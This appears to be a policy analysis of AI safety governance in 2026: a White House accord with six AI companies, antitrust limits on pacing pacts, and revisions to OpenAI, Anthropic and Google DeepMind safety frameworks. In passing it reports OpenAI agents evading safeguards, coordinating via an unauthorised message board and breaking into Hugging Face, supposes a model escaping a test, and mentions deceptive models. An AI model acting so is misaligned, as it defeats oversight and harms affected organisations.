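The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the four layers of checks that each company should set up. The first is internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

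Suppose a model escapes from a test and the company notices only three days later. The internal team should find out why the company noticed so late. The auditor might discover that nobody was monitoring that kind of test, and the board committee should then insist on a remedy. But if the committee does nothing, the accord gives no regulator the power to intervene.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, according to Gold and Talcott's *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (2026). But the accord creates no new legal duties and does not override state law. It therefore did not give OpenAI the relief from state rules that the company had requested in March 2025 in return for a voluntary partnership with the government.

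### Compared with the promises of 2023

| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Models covered | Only those more powerful than any then on the market | Frontier models in training and in use |
| Outside checks | Outsiders test the models | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
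| Who receives the results | The public, through reports on what models can and cannot do | A committee of the board |
| Security | Guard unreleased weights | Keep models from breaking into other systems |
| Relation to law | Promises last until regulation covers the same issues | Turning the measures into law may make sense eventually |

The accord is more detailed than the 2023 list about who inside a company is responsible for safety. It also reflects what had gone wrong since 2023, when the companies promised to protect their models from theft. In the accord, they promise to prevent their models from breaking into other people's computers.

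The accord is weaker on disclosure because the reports go to the board, not the public. Like the 2023 list, it sets no capability threshold at which a company must hold back a model. In that respect it falls short of what the companies had promised in Seoul and what Anthropic had promised on its own three years before the accord.

The 2023 commitments and the accord differ most in how they treat legislation. The 2023 signatories expected regulation to replace their promises, but the accord mentions laws or regulations only as something that might be worthwhile later. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes this reference as vague, though it leaves room for a stricter federal system.

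Meta's signature is still notable because the company had refused to sign any part of the EU's code of practice. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in 2023, are not among the six signatories.

### The dates set in December

The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company would form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and would "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee to review its compliance.

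These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask a company in January for the name of its auditor. They may also give it a little legal weight, since a company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor could face a consumer-protection case.

But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one on 31 December, receive its first report two years later and still have met every deadline. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have any minimum standards to audit. That might work well if the auditor helps identify what the standards should cover, but each company still writes its own standards.

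In *Schellman CEO* (2026), an opinion article in *Fortune*, Desai calls the accord's treatment of outside assessment a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter rules on who may perform them. Her question is still a good one. Critics of Anthropic's leaked bill raised the same problem when they objected that evaluators could certify themselves.

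The accord may still lead to audits sooner than the law does, since Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. If the six companies let their auditors start in early 2027 and publish what they find, the public could see findings a year earlier, but the accord does not require publication.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until mid-February, to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and model control and accountability (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its deadline falls about two weeks after the companies' last one, so it could use their progress to argue for or against legislation.

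### A first step or a substitute for law?

Administration officials presented the accord as a way for the industry to govern itself. Trump compared it to a constitution, called it "a form of protection" and told Semafor that "there should be tremendous self-regulation", as Gold and Talcott reported. His AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. On the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

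In these remarks, Trump and his advisers offered the companies' promises as an alternative to regulation. This is closer to what critics of scaling policies predicted in 2023 than the reasons Governors Newsom and Hochul gave for their decisions on state bills, which did not rely on the companies' promises. However, Trump had tried to block state AI laws long before the accord, so the accord may have given him a better argument without changing his mind. The companies' own safety frameworks also played no visible part in that argument.

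The companies were more careful. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg also called it "a start" and said it was not "the only thing that we will ever do". Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential". Amodei had been asking Congress for compulsory testing since June, so he fairly clearly meant that a law should follow. Zuckerberg could have meant either a law or a second accord.

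In a post three weeks before the signing, Lehane had set out OpenAI's position that industry standards would complement federal law, not replace it. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He said OpenAI would start work on voluntary standards at once, "with or without government support", beginning with how developers monitor their models for unintended behaviour. He also wanted companies to be legally required to notify any organisation whose protected systems or confidential information their models had breached. The accord covers monitoring, but none of its four layers requires companies to notify affected organisations.

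OpenAI's official position is also distinct from its president's political donations. In 2025, Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules while Brockman was one of the largest donors to Trump, who opposed such rules. The donation came a year before the accord, and there is no evidence that it influenced the terms.

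### Did the accord affect any bill?

Few members of Congress, if any, appear to have cited the accord for or against a particular bill. Johnson came closest to linking it with legislation when he praised its "layers of internal and external review" and added that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel". Both supporters and opponents of a federal law could find some encouragement in his remarks.

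Bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill had already stalled by the morning of the accord's signing, and it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The accord therefore cannot easily explain why the Senate had not acted, although some senators may have known it was coming and decided to wait.

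Two days after the signing, Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The timing alone does not show that the accord led to the objection.

Republican senator Josh Hawley was unpersuaded by self-policing. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he called for new AI regulation and described a forthcoming bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. By early December, members of Congress had also put forward three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, so the accord had evidently not stopped them from drafting laws.

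### The lawmakers who asked for a voluntary pact

Earlier in September, the legislators who wrote the main state laws had themselves asked the companies for a voluntary agreement. In an open letter, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on frontier developers to slow down together until safety research caught up. State senators Andrew Gounardes of New York and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois also signed the letter.

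The California Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* gives the lawmakers' reasons for seeking a pact. New reports had described how OpenAI's agents got around safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face. The lawmakers called this behaviour "a warning shot to us all". OpenAI was also unveiling GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own framework.

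Lawmakers proposed a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties would verify. The accord that followed included outside auditors but not what the lawmakers wanted most, a limit on the pace of development.

They stressed that their pact would not replace state, federal or international action. They wanted one because companies could act immediately while governments caught up. All three had spent months or years turning voluntary promises into law, so asking for a voluntary agreement is not always a way of avoiding legislation. It depends on whether the people proposing the agreement also want a law.

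### Why a promise to slow down may need a statute

On 21 September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on an antitrust suit over this kind of coordination. The suit claims that the four developers worked together to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. If they did, subscribers may have paid for weaker models than they would have got under competition.

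The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement. American antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down on its own, even if its rivals independently do the same, so OpenAI could pause its own training over the summer without antitrust risk. But if competitors promise each other to produce less, courts usually treat the promise as illegal, whatever the motive.

Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court answered that anyone who thought competition harmed an industry should ask Congress for an exemption. AI developers could argue that a pacing agreement is a safety standard, which courts treat more leniently, but they could not be sure of winning.

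Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive. Suppose four developers with a combined 20 million paying subscribers agree to delay their next models by six months, and a court finds that the delay cost each subscriber $5 a month. The damages would be $600 million, which antitrust law triples to $1.8 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect the entire sum from any one of the four.

A developer that would gladly slow down if its rivals did therefore has two bad choices. It can slow down alone and lose customers to less careful companies, or it can make an agreement and risk a lawsuit. A statute can solve both problems by requiring every developer to meet the same limit, so that they don't need to agree on one. The SAFE AI Act, one of the three December proposals, would allow limits of this kind. Congress could also exempt a pacing agreement from antitrust law, as it already does for some government-sponsored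 voluntary agreements for national defence.

The president's signature is not enough to protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it. The same reasoning would apply if the accord's regular meetings on safety standards turned into talks about when to release models. Audit standards are much less risky because they do not limit what a company sells. A letter from five state legislators could not protect the companies either, though a state might be able to do so by authorising a pact in law and actively supervising it.

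Companies may lobby together for a law without breaking antitrust rules, even if the law would reduce competition. So OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could jointly ask Congress to impose a slowdown that they might not be allowed to arrange among themselves. If a developer says antitrust law keeps it from slowing down but never asks for a statute or an exemption, it is probably using the law as an excuse. Antitrust law has never prevented a company from keeping a promise to pause that it made on its own.

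## How the frameworks changed while the laws were being debated

OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their early promises to hold back dangerous models. Companies may have good reasons to revise a framework, but a promise can replace a law only while the company keeps it.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, dropping the low and medium grades and keeping two thresholds, high and critical. Before releasing a model that reaches "high", OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "critical", OpenAI must halt its development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

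The new version covers fewer dangers. OpenAI removed persuasion, which it thought needed a response from society as a whole, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It also weakened its promise of outside checks. In 2023 it had accepted independent audits at times it chose, but under the new version it would bring in outside testers only if it thought a release warranted them, and only "when available and feasible".

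The most disputed change lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

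Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and a rival's equally capable model blocks only 20%. Anyone who wants such help can go to the rival, so OpenAI could argue that blocking only 50% would add little to the danger. A third company with the same clause could then go below 50%, as long as it stayed above 20%. OpenAI included the requirement to stay above the rival's level to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but it only stops companies from lowering their safeguards to the level of the weakest.

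OpenAI's clause resembles the "white knight clause" that Campos criticised in 2023, but it is narrower because OpenAI can act only on proof of what a rival has done, not on fear alone. Fortune reported criticism of OpenAI's clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI.

OpenAI attributed the revision to stronger models, more frequent releases, a growing number of developers and its own experience, and did not cite the absence of regulation. But a month earlier, it had asked the federal government to exempt companies from state safety rules in return for a voluntary partnership. A law requiring minimum safeguards from every American developer would have addressed much of the problem that led OpenAI to write the clause.

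### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached the critical threshold. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be critical for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. Two weeks after the August report, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had crossed the critical threshold.

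Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. This is roughly what the 2025 framework required for a critical model, although OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI decides when it has specified good enough safeguards, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it resumed too soon.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

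In the autumn OpenAI announced stricter practices. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The company was still working on a framework to codify this. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

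These measures are stronger than anything in the 2025 text, but OpenAI also began to stress the disadvantages of acting alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which the company, Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's pause in training and testing put it at a competitive disadvantage. They proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards adequate at each of a series of thresholds, but did not set the exact thresholds. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had called for governments to support such collective action with measures that "shift incentives".

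### Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice

Anthropic's changes were more gradual at first. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed sixfold safety margin from its testing rules and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard.

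Anthropic narrowed the standard just before having to meet it, though its reasoning may well be right. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its protections.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave up its central promise, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

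Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most clearly from its own commitments on models that could help a moderately resourced team with expert support develop a new biological weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. It recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model won't significantly increase the danger. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as its existing level 3 measures and will cover more uses, and that it will offer policy advice on detecting such threats.

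Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some circumstances. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which its policy defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
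| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

Critics of scaling policies worry most about the last situation. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy did not cover, and described the change as mostly a clarification.

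Anthropic's stated reason was that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research. It admitted that this had not yet happened but wanted to prepare for it. The policy names no rival. Shapero reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) that the company had hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, which never came. According to a summary in MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic also complained of slow regulation in the announcement accompanying the policy and said the highest safety levels were almost impossible to reach alone.

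The new version also adds obligations. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and set public safety goals, although it calls the goals "not hard commitments". If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The report must then also describe what Anthropic did to "encourage appropriate regulatory action", which ties the company's lobbying to its safety policy.

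In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asked, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic could always amend the policy, and its first version allowed an exception for extreme emergencies. But a reader of that version would have expected a pause if the safeguards were not ready, whatever other companies were doing.

Nine months later Anthropic did delay a model. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its scaling policy. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 30 November Amodei announced a six-week delay, which moved the next model to January, and the transfer of more than 100 staff to safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,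 2026), he called the company's steps voluntary and unilateral and said he hoped to formalise them over time. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version of its scaling policy as current, so it had not yet added these steps to the policy.

### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Most of the known changes widened its scope. The second version added measures against deceptive models, which pursue their own aims while appearing to cooperate. The third covered models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, and put more emphasis on models used inside the company, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. The fourth raised the security standard to cover insiders and well-resourced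 non-state groups. Anthropic had reduced its own standard's coverage of insiders a year earlier.

Google DeepMind had less to weaken in its framework, because the first version already let the company choose other measures instead of a pause. The company has also kept control of the decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

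Google DeepMind attributed its September 2025 revision to work with outside experts and did not present it as a response to any particular rival. But the framework includes a point similar to Anthropic's. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. Yet in March 2025 Google had asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models without specifying what a federal law should require instead.

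### Have the companies kept their promises?

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments were due to publish a safety framework by February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research group METR (formerly ARC Evals), counts twelve developers that had done so. The count dates from between May 2025 and February 2026, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework was current. Since 16 companies signed on the first day and others joined later, at least four missed the deadline by several months or more.

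*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure how good the promises are, not whether the companies kept them.

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues tested compliance more directly in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the 2023 commitments into a detailed scoring guide and used it to score 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. That low figure is better evidence of secrecy than of poor security, because a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would have scored badly. Even so, legislators have little reason to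 accept a promise in place of a law when outsiders cannot check whether the promise is kept.

The best-known dispute over a single model concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released it to the public in March 2025 without a model card. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller version at the end of April. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

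The Seoul commitments gave both sides some support. Signatories had promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but had set no deadline for reporting on each model. Under SB 53, a developer has to publish its report when it releases the model, so a report published three weeks later would be late. A court might still have to decide whether an experimental version counts as a release.

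Companies have also kept some of their commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic finished building an automated system for finding weaknesses in its protections against biological weapons in October 2026, almost three months before the target date. The company compared the system with the results of its reward programmes for outside testers. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

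### What SB 53 does when a company rewrites its framework

SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but the law did not prevent the change. A company may weaken the framework it publishes under SB 53 if it publishes and justifies the change within 30 days, and the attorney general cannot reject the change for making the framework weaker. A company therefore violates SB 53 if it ignores its framework or changes it secretly, but not if it openly lowers its standards.

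OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their legal frameworks separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic wrote in its February policy that it deals with SB 53's requirements in separate documents. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework still contains internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", while the new document applies only the relevant parts of it.

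There are sensible reasons to keep the legally required framework separate from a company's own, since the laws define catastrophic risk differently from the companies. But this lets a company leave its most demanding promises out of the document that California enforces. Suppose OpenAI's promise to halt work on a critical model appears only in its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI broke it, the attorney general would have a much harder case than if the promise were also in the governance framework, and might have to rely on consumer-protection law.

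### Two conclusions from the same revisions

Critics see the revisions as proof that promises cannot replace law. OpenAI and Anthropic each made a promise when the dangerous models were hypothetical and qualified it as those models came closer to existing. A statute can change too, as New York's did before it took effect, but a company cannot change it without a vote by legislators.

The companies reply that no single developer can hold back for long, and their reasoning is sound. Suppose two developers would each earn $8 billion if both held back a dangerous model. If only one did, it would earn $2 billion and its rival $10 billion. If neither did, accidents and public anger would leave each with $4 billion. Whatever its rival does, each company earns $2 billion more by releasing the model, so both release it and earn $4 billion instead of $8 billion. A law that reliably fined a company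 more than $2 billion for the release would change that decision. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too small to do so, even if the law banned such releases.

A promise to hold back only while the other developer does might also work. If both developers made this promise and could quickly see when the other stopped holding back, releasing first would soon leave both with $4 billion instead of $8 billion. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safeguards follows this logic. But it applies only if all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards, so a single one without them would free Anthropic from the promise.

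The delays of 2026 show that companies can sometimes pause unilaterally despite competition. Those delays lasted weeks, though, and a company that needed a year to make a model safe would face a much harder choice.

If the companies are right about competition, they have a strong reason to want a binding rule. Anthropic drew that conclusion in its policy, writing that the best way to carry out its recommendations was probably for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers. OpenAI reached a similar position more than a year after it added its clause about rivals. A developer that cites its competitors when it weakens a promise, and then lobbies against a rule that would bind those competitors too, is using the competition argument only when it saves money.

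National laws would solve only part of the problem, because an American statute cannot stop a Chinese developer from releasing a model in China. For this reason, Anthropic asks countries in its policy to harmonise their rules. Amodei wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.
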